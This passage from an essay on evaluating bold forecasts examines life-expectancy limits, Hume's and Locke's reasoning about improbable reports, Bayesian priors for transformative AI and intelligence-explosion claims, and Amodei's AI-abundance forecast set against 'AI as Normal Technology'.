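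### The broken ceilings

In the twentieth century, many experts named a limit, usually to the average length of life rather than the longest. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, the demographers Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) compared such limits with the highest national life expectancy for women in each year since 1840. That record had risen by about 2.5 years a decade for 160 years, or about 40 years in total.

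The statistician Louis Dublin announced in 1928 that life expectancy could never reach 65. It was already above 65 in New Zealand. According to Roser's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (2020), life expectancy passed the published ceilings within five years on average. That average can't include any ceiling that still stands, but the record is still very poor. The experts had the statistics that Malthus lacked, yet they mistook the best results of their own time for the limit.

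Life expectancy has passed predicted limits, but this doesn't show that it has no limit. A gardener who says no carnation will exceed four inches may be wrong within five years, but his error doesn't make a carnation the size of a cabbage any more likely. The apparently steady rise in record life expectancy also depends partly on weak data. Norway held the record in the middle of the nineteenth century, but its early registers missed some deaths. New Zealand's figures for the decades around 1900 covered only its non-Maori population, a small group with many immigrants, who tend to be healthier than average. Some demographers therefore think the record rose in several stages at different speeds.

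If world life expectancy kept rising by a quarter of a year every year, it would reach 91 by 2100, according to the blog Economics from the Top Down. In the blog's account, lifespans probably can't keep growing this way, and people who extend the trend misunderstand what produced it. Much of the early gain came from fewer children dying, and a country can reduce its child deaths to nearly zero only once.

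### The dispute since 2024

In October 2024 the American demographer S. Jay Olshansky and his co-authors published a paper in *Nature Aging* on the "implausibility of radical life extension" in this century. They examined the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed. According to the German medical journal *sportärztezeitung*, they expect at most 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100 unless somebody finds a way to slow ageing itself.

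The researchers used "radical life extension" in their title to mean a gain in life expectancy of about three years a decade. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* describes that as the normal pace in developed countries for most of the twentieth century. The blogger Ottsjo, who follows longevity research, complains that the paper has no evidence for its provocative title. The complaint is unfair by the researchers' definition, but most people would take the phrase to mean living to 150 or more, and thirty years of death rates under ordinary medicine can't rule out a treatment that doesn't exist yet.

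Olshansky's side has sometimes claimed too much as well. *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* says that the paper showed "definitively" that the period of rapid increases is over. The physician Peter Attia makes a more careful case from the same data. Maximum lifespan has stagnated while deaths have become concentrated in a narrower range of ages, which he takes as further evidence that people are approaching a limit. The narrower range alone doesn't show that, because preventing early deaths would narrow the range whether or not there was a limit.

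Critics answered in *Human life expectancies are still rising* that Olshansky had followed a fixed list of countries, while Oeppen and Vaupel had followed the record, which passes from one country to another. They added two decades of data and concluded that the record was rising as before. Both sides can be right about their own figures, since the record can keep rising while gains slow in most countries. A government planning its pensions needs the figures for its own population, but the record is more useful to someone asking whether people have reached a limit.

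Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, measured life expectancy in 23 rich countries by year of birth instead of calendar year. Ordinary life expectancy combines the death rates of one calendar year, so the figure for 1938 does not reflect the antibiotics and heart drugs that a girl born that year would later receive. Among women born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. If that trend continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

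The researchers used six methods to forecast how long women born from 1939 to 2000 would live. In these forecasts, the gain in average lifespan fell by 37% to 52%, to between 0.22 and 0.29 years per year of birth, and none of the groups reached an average of 100.

Forecasts of this kind have often been too low, so the researchers tested five of the methods on women born from 1919 to 1938, whose life expectancy they already knew. One widely used method was 2.4 years too low on average. This error is about four-fifths of the gap between the method's new forecast and the old trend for women born in the following twenty years. For the most accurate method, the error was about an eighth of the gap.

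The stronger evidence is that most of the slowdown has already happened. In Switzerland, 54% of it came from smaller gains before the age of five and another 16% from smaller gains between five and twenty, ages that everyone in the study had already passed. When the researchers doubled the forecast fall in Swiss death rates, the gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years, still below the 0.52 for the earlier generations. They add that their results are not evidence for or against a biological limit.

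*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for hope about the places where people live longest. It covers 450 regions in 13 western European countries from 1992 to 2019. In the 1990s, life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–2019, the yearly gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days. Much of the slowdown occurred between the ages of 55 and 74, and in parts of Germany death rates at those ages had risen.

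Bonnet and colleagues describe gains in the leading regions as remarkably stable, and infer that life expectancy hasn't reached its limit. In the top tenth of regions, however, women's life expectancy rose by 60 days a year in the 1990s but 44 in the 2010s. The highest regional life expectancy for women rose by 49 days a year over the whole period, or about 1.3 years a decade, roughly half the pace Oeppen and Vaupel found for the world record. Japan held that record for most of the period, though, so a slower rise in Europe doesn't prove that the record slowed.

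Bonnet and colleagues also point out that many people in the 1960s thought the gains were over, because rich countries had already defeated most infectious diseases. Then deaths from heart disease fell. Deaths from cancer or dementia could fall in a similar way, but we can't infer from the earlier surprise when that would happen, or whether the drop would be large enough to restore the old pace of gains.

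### Slowing ageing itself

The strongest forecasts today concern ageing rather than particular diseases. In *Escape Velocity*, the British researcher de Grey (2004) argued that society should take the prospect of limitless lifespans seriously. He suggested that treatments could repair some of the damage of ageing and so keep people alive until better treatments arrived. If science added more than a year of remaining life for every year that passed, people could put off old age indefinitely.

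De Grey sided with the bioethicist Leon Kass, who had said that modest success in science often leads to advances far greater than anyone expected. Malthus had objected to this kind of step from a small improvement to an unlimited one. De Grey does at least propose a mechanism, but his argument depends on the first treatment working in people and every new one arriving in time.

Animal experiments provide some support for the first step. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, points out that scientists have lengthened the maximum lifespan of animals with restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin. He concludes that animals have no fixed limit and that people needn't have one either. But a mouse that lives a third longer still dies within a few years, so the experiments show that the maximum can be raised in some species, not that there is no limit.

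No drug has yet been proven to extend healthy life in people, according to the review *Translating Geroscience Into Clinical Practice*. *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century Still Seems Foolish*, an article on the website Fight Aging!, argues that medicine used to treat only the diseases of old age, and that researchers have just begun to attack their cause. It is therefore reasonable, the article argues, to expect more from this work than from earlier medicine, which lengthened life only as a by-product. But hardly any of the new treatments have reached patients, as the article acknowledges, so nobody knows how well they will work.

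### What a bet in 1798 would have settled

Suppose an admirer of Condorcet had bet Malthus in 1798 that average life expectancy in England would double by 2026, that somebody would verifiably live to 150 by then, and that human life has no assignable limit. Malthus would have lost the first bet, since English life expectancy has risen from under 40 to about 81. He would have won the second, although that wouldn't strictly count against Condorcet, who gave no dates or ages. The third could never be settled, because a limit may always lie just beyond the oldest age reached, and any record may still be broken.

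Someone who rejected all of these forecasts in 1798 because they sounded utopian would have been wrong about average lifespan. Accepting the strongest forecast now because the average has risen would be an equal mistake. People who disagree about whether the sceptics of 1798 were right are often judging different forecasts.

That listener also could not have decided which man to believe by how utopian the forecasts sounded. Godwin and Condorcet both expected life to grow longer without any limit we could name, but Condorcet relied on medicine, food and housing, where people could already see some improvement, while Godwin relied on cheerfulness. Malthus's demand for an indication would have separated them well enough if he had applied it to the causes of death as well as to the past length of life. The same demand applies to Amodei's forecast of doubled lifespans. Doubling them would require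 slowing ageing itself, so two centuries of falling child deaths do very little to support the forecast.

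## What evidence a transformative forecast should bring

Malthus wanted some indication from the past before he would believe a forecast. How strong that indication needs to be depends on how improbable the forecast was beforehand. Two British philosophers had already discussed this problem with much the same example, a man from a hot country who hears about ice.

### The king of Siam and the Indian prince

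In "Of Probability", a chapter of his 1690 *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke describes a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes became so hard in cold weather that men walked on it, and that it would even bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the earlier strange stories because the ambassador seemed a sober and fair man, "but now I am sure you lie".

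Locke thought that a claim becomes probable through its fit with our own experience or through the testimony of others. An Englishman who hears that somebody walked on ice has both. The king of Siam, who had never seen ice, had only testimony, so he had to consider how many witnesses there were, how honest and skilled they were, and whether they had a reason to lie. Locke doubted that even the most trustworthy witness could convince a man whose experience had always contradicted the claim.

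In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", although he was wrong. The prince was right to demand very strong testimony because frost was so unlike anything he knew. But frost didn't contradict his experience, since he had never seen water in a Russian winter and couldn't be sure what it would do there. Hume says a dead man's return to life is different because it contradicts what people have observed in every age and country. He would believe a report of such an event only if it would be a greater miracle for the report to be false.

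Most forecasts of new technology are like frost to Hume's Indian prince, who had never seen water freeze but had no experience that contradicted it. Nobody has seen a drug double the human lifespan, but nobody has tested such a drug and watched it fail either. A perpetual-motion machine is closer to Hume's example of a dead man coming back to life, because it contradicts a law that people have tested in many different conditions.

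The line between the two isn't sharp. The king had seen water stay liquid even on the coldest days of his life, but whether this counted against ice in Holland depended on how different he thought a Dutch winter was. Hume admits that reasoning by analogy would have misled the king, since water hardens suddenly at the freezing point instead of thickening as it cools. Someone who has watched a technology improve slowly for years can make the same mistake by assuming it will keep improving slowly.

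The king's error was being sure that the ambassador was lying. Suppose he gave water turning solid a 1 in 1,000 chance, and thought the ambassador 100 times as likely to tell the story if it was true as if it was false. By the odds formula, he should then have given the story about a 9% chance of being true. A second, equally reliable witness who told the same story without being able to coordinate with the first would have raised this to 91%. Siamese envoys spent the winter of 1686–87 in France, so a king of Siam could eventually have checked the story with his own people.

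A forecaster's honesty counts for less than that of an ambassador describing a country he has visited, because the forecaster hasn't seen the future he describes. His evidence has to come from what people can measure, build or calculate now.

### Extraordinary claims

Carl Sagan popularised a version of Hume's advice in the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". "Extraordinary" could mean strange, important or improbable. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) takes it to mean improbable, so a claim with a low prior probability needs strong evidence before anyone should give it much credence.

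Evidence raises a claim's probability to 50% when its likelihood ratio equals the prior odds against the claim. A prior of 1 in 100 requires a ratio of 99, and a prior of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999. Ordinary results can combine to produce a large ratio. Three independent results, each ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, have a combined ratio of 1,000. Jenner's series of children who resisted smallpox was evidence of this kind.

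Thorstad, a philosopher, applies the slogan to the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in less than 18 months. Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that such fast growth would follow. He thinks people should give it a low probability until its advocates offer many excellent reasons to expect it. He says it isn't enough to show that the growth is physically possible or to offer a few suggestive considerations.

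He doesn't say how low the prior should be, but the conclusion depends heavily on it. If a reader finds the evidence 20 times as probable with an intelligence explosion as without one, a prior of 1% rises to about 17%, but a prior of 1 in 10,000 rises only to about 0.2%.

Some of Thorstad's reasons for doubt are also easy to count twice. His first is that the claim is extraordinary. Others include that good ideas get harder to find and that growth runs into bottlenecks. But these partly explain why very fast growth is so unusual, so a low prior may already include them.

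### Karnofsky's rival priors

Karnofsky answered a similar demand in August 2021, more than a year before Thorstad first circulated his paper. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Transformative AI here means, roughly, AI that could do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky says his own first reaction to such forecasts was that they were too wild. He thinks people who react this way usually have in mind a simple reason to think the forecast is improbable. When a founder says her company will be the next Google, for example, they think of all the companies that didn't become Google. This gives them a prior, and they can then ask what is different about her company.

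For transformative AI, Karnofsky found several such priors, and they differ widely. One comes from counting centuries. People have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, so if the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky gives a 15% to 30% chance that this century is the most important, in one sense or another. Getting from 1 in 100,000 to even 15% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 18,000.

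He replies that this century wasn't picked at random. Most of those centuries had few people and hardly any technical progress. He prefers a prior of about 1 in 1,000, based on the guess that people will start a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100,000 years. That is still only about a hundredth of his own estimate, and he accepts that he needs evidence to make up the difference.

Another prior comes from how long researchers have been trying to build AI, which was about 65 years when Karnofsky wrote. A report by Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run, based its estimate on the length and scale of that effort and used almost no information about the technology itself. Its best guess was a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100. Raising that to two-thirds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 8.

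Even this prior depends on an assumption about how hard the problem is. The rule used earlier for failed prophecies adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Applied to 65 years of AI research without success, it gives a 54% chance of success by 2100. With 299 imaginary failures instead of one, which assumes a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, the same record gives 18%.

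So a sceptic who asks for extraordinary evidence should say which prior he has in mind. But the figures above don't all concern the same claim. Human-level AI could arrive by 2100 without making this the most important century, so a person can start with a prior near 20% for AI arriving by then and a much lower one for this being the most important century.

### Is every view of the future extraordinary?

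Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, argues that sceptics hold extraordinary beliefs too. He thinks technology developed this century could let people, or their digital descendants, settle the galaxy. A sceptic might expect this to take 100,000 years. But on a chart of the galaxy's history, which covers billions of years, both forecasts fall on the same spot, so the sceptic also believes that we live right at the start of its settlement.

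Someone who thinks the transformation will never happen has to be confident that technology can't achieve it, that future people won't choose it, or that humanity will go extinct first. Karnofsky thinks there is a more than 50% chance that it never happens for one reason or another, but he would find it very odd to call this overwhelmingly likely.

This is a good reply to people who think that only believers need evidence. But "wild" can't mean improbable here. Either somebody from Earth eventually settles the galaxy or nobody does, so the two probabilities add up to 100% and at least one must be 50% or more. At least one of these views therefore isn't extraordinary in Thorstad's sense, however strange it looks. The argument is also little evidence about dates. A reader could agree that we live very early in the galaxy's history and still give transformative AI only a 1% chance by 2100.

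Karnofsky's best argument against treating the present as normal is a calculation in *This Can't Go On*. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for as long as anyone can remember. Take 2%, which doubles output about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, output would have grown by a factor of

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

The Milky Way has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in 8,200 years without going faster than light. People would therefore have to get more out of every atom than the whole world economy produces today.

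Some readers objected that people can create more value without using more material, as when someone writes a better song. Karnofsky answered with a deliberately absurd example in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He supposes that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as a year of today's world output, that every second of her year is that good, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having such a year. At 2% annual growth, he calculates, the economy would pass this total in 9,150 years. He gives the year ten times too many seconds, but correcting this shortens the time by only a little over a century. He adds that this doesn't prove such growth is impossible.

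Growth in energy use would reach a limit much sooner. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, if energy use on Earth grew by 2% a year, the waste heat would make the surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy.

The calculation shows that growth at today's rate is temporary, but not when it will end or whether stagnation, collapse or much faster growth will follow. Over 80 years, 2% growth multiplies output by less than five, which no law of physics prevents.

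### Physical law and molecular assemblers

A prior is only a starting point. To move away from it, a reader needs to examine the forecast itself, and these questions help:

- Does it respect known physical law?
- Can people get there by steps that are useful in themselves?
- Could anyone show it to be false before its final date?
- Does a present trend or mechanism lead to it, and what would stop that?
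- Has an "if" in the argument turned into a "when"?

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed a method he called exploratory engineering, which means working out what kinds of machine known physics would allow before anyone has the tools to build them. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this for space travel in 1903, when he calculated that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could leave the Earth. Drexler recommends designs that are easy to analyse and have wide safety margins, even if nobody would ever want to build them. These designs show the minimum of what is possible, but they don't show what people will build, or when.

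Drexler's own example was the molecular assembler, a machine that would make products by guiding molecules into place one after another. He expected such machines to make goods extremely cheap. Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize, said the machines could never work, and the two argued about it in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003.

Smalley objected that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once. To control them all, an assembler would need many tiny fingers, which wouldn't fit into the space and would stick to the atoms they held. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and would instead bring reactive molecules together in the right position. He pointed to ribosomes, the molecular machines in every living cell that build proteins step by step. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. An assembler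 that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

Drexler and Smalley disagreed about chemistry, not about basic laws such as the conservation of energy. Those laws are well known, but it is often too hard to calculate from them what a complicated machine would do. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing would be, and recommended experiments. A Japanese group had already used the tip of a microscope in 2003 to lift a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back. That result slightly supports Drexler's case, but two decades later nobody has built anything like a general-purpose assembler.

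A reader can reject a forecast that clearly breaks a well-tested law. Passing that test shows only that the forecast might be possible, which is also true of many things nobody will ever make. The reader should also check whether the law rules out the goal or just one design. In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans cites the Bell Rocket Belt, which flew a man for 21 seconds and burned almost a litre of fuel a second. Half an hour's flight would have taken nearly two tonnes of fuel, more than anyone could carry. Evans says that only a change in the laws of physics could have improved it. That is true of the rocket, but jet packs that take in air have since kept people up for several minutes.

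### Useful steps along the way

Evans mainly compares the Rocket Belt with the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, whose best flight in 1903 lasted 59 seconds. Both looked like expensive toys. He thinks calling an invention a toy is uninformative, and so is replying that people always say that. The difference was that engineers could see how to improve the aeroplane. Louis Blériot flew one across the English Channel in 1909, and although it took many more steps before aeroplanes replaced ocean liners, each step was useful in itself.

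Useful steps matter because someone will pay for each one, even if the final goal turns out to be impossible. Every child whom Jenner's followers vaccinated was safer whether or not smallpox ever disappeared. But Etzler wanted to start with machines that let one man do the work of 1,000. If his idea was sound, a farmer could have begun with a machine that did the work of ten. The computer scientist Nick Szabo suggests looking for the easier version of any grand proposal and asking why nobody has pursued it. His example is the plan to found communities on structures at sea. Living permanently on a cruise ship would be easier, but hardly anyone does it.

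A forecast can fail this test and still come true. Clarke's two pieces of uranium are no use as a weapon until there is enough of the metal in one place, but governments paid for the complete atomic bomb because they were at war. Sometimes a missing part also comes from elsewhere. Evans mentions the inventor Hiram Maxim, who thought he had solved every problem of flight except how to make a steam engine powerful enough for its weight. The petrol engine later solved that problem. Evans rightly says that waiting for something like this isn't a plan.

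A clear path can also end before the goal. Evans suspected this had happened with self-driving cars, which were most of the way there but might need a new idea for the last 10%. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, so the path went further than he feared.

### Finding out early

Szabo also advises asking whether the forecaster has proposed a cheap experiment that could soon show the forecast to be false. He is especially wary of inventions that are always thirty years away. If someone made a similar forecast thirty years ago, he wants the new forecaster to explain why it was wrong.

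Early tests help because either result changes how likely the forecast is to be true. Suppose a forecast for 2050 has a 10% chance of being true, and its author names a milestone for 2030. Engineers have a 90% chance of reaching the milestone if the forecast is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Reaching it would raise the forecast's probability to 25%, and missing it would lower the probability to about 1.6%. Without a milestone, investors would have to wait until 2050 to learn anything. But a milestone that engineers would reach whether or not the forecast is true is useless as a test, however impressive it sounds.

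Szabo goes too far when he says that an unfalsifiable prediction has almost no chance of being true because people can invent endless numbers of them. An asteroid several kilometres across will very probably hit the Earth in the next billion years. Nobody alive could ever show this to be false, but the number of craters on the Earth and the Moon makes it a very safe prediction. Szabo should instead distrust forecasts that no present evidence could make more or less likely.

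### Trends and what stops them

A trend is better evidence than a bare possibility, but a process heading for a ceiling can look just like one with no ceiling at all. Imagine that something starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. In one case it keeps doubling, and in the other it slows smoothly as it approaches 1,000:

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
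| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

From five years of figures, hardly anyone could tell whether growth will continue or level off. A forecaster who wants to extend the trend to year 15 has to know what is causing the growth and what might stop it.

Thorstad gives the classic example of extending a trend too far. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population growth and calculated that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. There are now a little over eight billion people, and in 2024 the United Nations expected the number to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The curve had fitted the past well, but growth slowed as women began having fewer children.

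Karnofsky cites a similar curve for the world economy. Growth has sped up over thousands of years, and a model that continues the acceleration gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He warns against putting much weight on this projection, and uses it mainly to show that explosive growth is less contrary to history than it looks. That use is reasonable, because the population example shows that such a pattern can last for a very long time and then end within a few decades.

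Thorstad is most convincing on what might stop an intelligence explosion. He says researchers find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Bottlenecks can also slow progress. If nine-tenths of a job can be done instantly but the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes only ten times faster.

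One of Thorstad's examples also shows how growth can continue. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, even though each doubling took 18 times as much research effort by the end as it had at the start. They kept up by increasing research effort by about 7% a year. If machines could do the research, effort might grow much faster. Whether progress would then speed up depends on whether the number of machine researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and we can't tell that from Thorstad's figures alone.

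His argument from performance also depends on the unit of measurement. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But on the usual rating scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

The burden of proof is still on whoever forecasts an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines, and pointed to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who achieved far more than an average person would have. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries still remained. It can't show that the pattern would hold through many generations of machines.

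### When "if" turns into "when"

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann described another weakness in a 2007 article in the journal *NanoEthics*. Writers on future technology often begin by saying that if some device becomes possible, it will have alarming or wonderful consequences. A few pages later they discuss what to do about those consequences as if the device were coming, without having argued that it is. Nordmann thought this diverted scarce ethical concern from real problems to imaginary ones.

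Suppose a device for reading thoughts has a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and that if it exists, there is an 80% chance that employers will use it on their staff. The chance that employers will be reading thoughts in 2050 is then about 4%. A writer who spends twenty pages on the employers can easily leave readers thinking it is 80%.

Rebecca Roache, a British philosopher, replied in the same journal in 2008 that ethicists who avoided speculation would leave science without guidance and give up some of their most important work. She thought they should concentrate on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, even if it isn't the most likely outcome. She is right that an outcome with a 4% chance can deserve a great deal of thought, but its importance doesn't make it more likely. Nordmann's complaint about the missing step is still a good test of a forecast, even for readers who reject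 his advice about what ethicists should study.

### The forecast that little will change

Thorstad rejects one kind of growth, but he doesn't predict that the world will stay much as it is. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 1% chance still has 99% to divide among other futures, some of which may be very strange. Saying that little will change by 2100 is also a forecast, and anyone who makes it should answer the same questions.

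A forecaster who expects little to change by 2100 first has to say what that means. If the economy keeps growing by 2% a year, output in 2100 will be more than four times what it is now, which is a large change. If the forecaster means that daily life will stay roughly the same, that would be a sharp break with the past two centuries.

Physical law easily allows growth to continue at 2% for that long, but a forecast of steady growth needs a mechanism as much as a forecast of explosive growth does. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find is a problem for steady growth too. The chip industry kept to its trend only by increasing its research effort year after year, and the world can't keep adding researchers at that rate once its population stops growing, unless machines do some of the research. So the sceptic has to explain why growth will neither slow down nor speed up.

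The trend the sceptic relies on also depends on the starting date he chooses. Karnofsky charts the same data on the world economy twice. From 1950 it is a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and from 5000 BC it is a curve that shoots up at the end. The sceptic may have good reasons to trust the shorter chart, since the modern economy works very differently from that of ancient Egypt, but he has to give them.

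Someone who predicts little change can also treat a conditional claim as an unconditional one. "If nothing unexpected happens, 2060 will look much like today" is hard to dispute, but it becomes a forecast only when the condition is dropped. Since 1800, something unexpected has happened in every period as long as the one between now and 2060.

Finally, he should make a claim that could fail early. For example, he might say that world economic growth will average between 1% and 7% a year in every decade until 2100. It did in all seven decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The rule that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives him an 89% chance of being right about any one decade, but only a 50% chance of being right about all eight from the 2020s to the 2090s. If he is more confident than that, he needs evidence about what will keep growth in that range.

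## Forecasts of abundance from artificial intelligence

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a forecast nearly as complete as Etzler's. It described what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, if everything goes right. By powerful AI he meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026, or take much longer.

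| Area | What Amodei thinks could happen |
|---|---|
| Health | Medicine prevents or treats nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and doubles the lifespan to 150 |
| Neuroscience | Doctors can cure most mental illness, and people get help with everyday problems such as poor concentration |
| Poverty | About half of the health benefits reach even the poorest countries, and in a "dream scenario" developing economies grow by 20% a year |
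| Governance | Courts become fairer, public services improve and democracy spreads |
| Work | In the long run AI does nearly everything so cheaply that the present economic system stops making sense |

The prediction that powerful AI will arrive is a capability forecast. Amodei's best-known claim, that it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, is about the speed of science. His claims about poverty, government and work are social forecasts, and he is much less sure of them. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy and peace, and he says some of his ideas about government "may be unrealistically utopian". He also admits that he has no clear answers about work.

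Amodei's five to ten years start only when powerful AI arrives, much as Etzler's ten years were to start when an association was founded. Even if powerful AI had arrived at the beginning of 2026, the forecast would come due between 2031 and 2036, so it is too early to say that Amodei has missed a date.

### Why ten times faster and not a hundred

Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He uses the economists' point that an air force short of planes gains little from extra pilots, and asks what would limit progress if intelligence were plentiful. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments take time. Physicists may lack the data to choose between theories, however clever they are. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and laws restrict what anyone may do, and nothing travels faster than light.

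He estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks there could be ten times as many with many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of the discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists had also known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. He doubts a hundredfold increase because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

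This is a real mechanism, though parts of it are open to doubt. People who make several great discoveries may also have the best laboratories and the most money, and AI wouldn't supply either. It is also easy to say in hindsight that CRISPR deserved attention in the 1990s, but an AI that followed up every curious finding about bacteria would need an enormous amount of laboratory time.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, six of them in human trials. If AI eliminated the laboratory work, the drug would still take six years. Companies could test ten times as many drugs at once, but if they had to learn from one set of trials before designing the next drugs, they would finish only one round in a decade. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he expects about a year for a drug with an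 equally clear effect. His timetable therefore depends on the new drugs being unusually effective. The timetable is hardest to meet for ageing, because an effect on lifespan takes decades to show. He hopes researchers could instead measure reliable early signs of ageing, and concedes that people might double the human lifespan before they know they have done so.

Two of his figures don't quite add up. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, he says, so science is already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. But at that rate the share of today's death rate remaining after 50 and 100 years would be

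0.98^50 ≈ 0.36 and 0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

Fifty to 100 years of ordinary progress would cut the cancer death rate by 64% to 87%, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. To reach 95% in his five to ten years, medicine would have to do more than fit a century of ordinary progress into that time. He does name a possible source of the extra progress, drugs that attack cancer at its very beginning.

He also says that growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000, to China's present level in five to ten years. China's output per person is around $13,000. At 20% growth, sub-Saharan Africa's would be about $5,000 after five years and would take more than ten years to reach $13,000, or longer if the population kept growing.

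Neither slip ruins the forecast, since an 87% fall in cancer deaths would still be astonishing. His prediction that lifespans will double has a bigger problem, because it extends a trend that came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, as he partly acknowledges.

### Avoiding the sound of science fiction

Amodei had put off writing about the benefits of AI partly because he didn't want to sound like a propagandist, or like a prophet leading people to salvation. He also thought that writers on radical futures adopt a "sci-fi" tone, which makes people take their claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. So he says "powerful AI" instead of "AGI", which he thinks has picked up too much hype. He leaves out copying minds into computers because he doesn't expect it within the ten years he considers, although he thinks it is almost certainly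 possible in principle.

Leaving out the copied minds makes the forecast more probable, because it then contains one fewer prediction that could fail. Changing the vocabulary only makes the forecast look more sober.

He expects many readers to find the result "an absurd fantasy" anyway. In the sections on health he answers them with biology, whereas Altman compared us with our grandparents. He comes closest to the argument from past observers in the section on work, where he has the least evidence. Hunter-gatherers, he says, might not have understood how a mechanised society could provide for everyone. He adds that a new economic system might sound crazy too, but that civilisation has come through such changes before. That may be true, but it doesn't show what people would live on if nobody needed their labour. He mentions a universal basic income and suspects it would be only a small part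 of the answer.

Amodei also finds something "blindingly obvious" about his vision, because different attempts to imagine a good world lead to roughly the same place. That agreement shows how widely people want such a world, but it isn't evidence that they will get it.

### The case for slow change

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They contrast their view with both utopian and dystopian visions of AI, but they don't treat sounding utopian as a reason to disbelieve a forecast. Nearly all of their argument is about how AI would produce its effects. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

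"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a new AI method has to be turned into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change around it. Electric power did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around production lines. The delays are longer where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a prediction was of little use.

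Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. One survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI in August 2024, but they point out that this use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology improves quickly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. But they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one.

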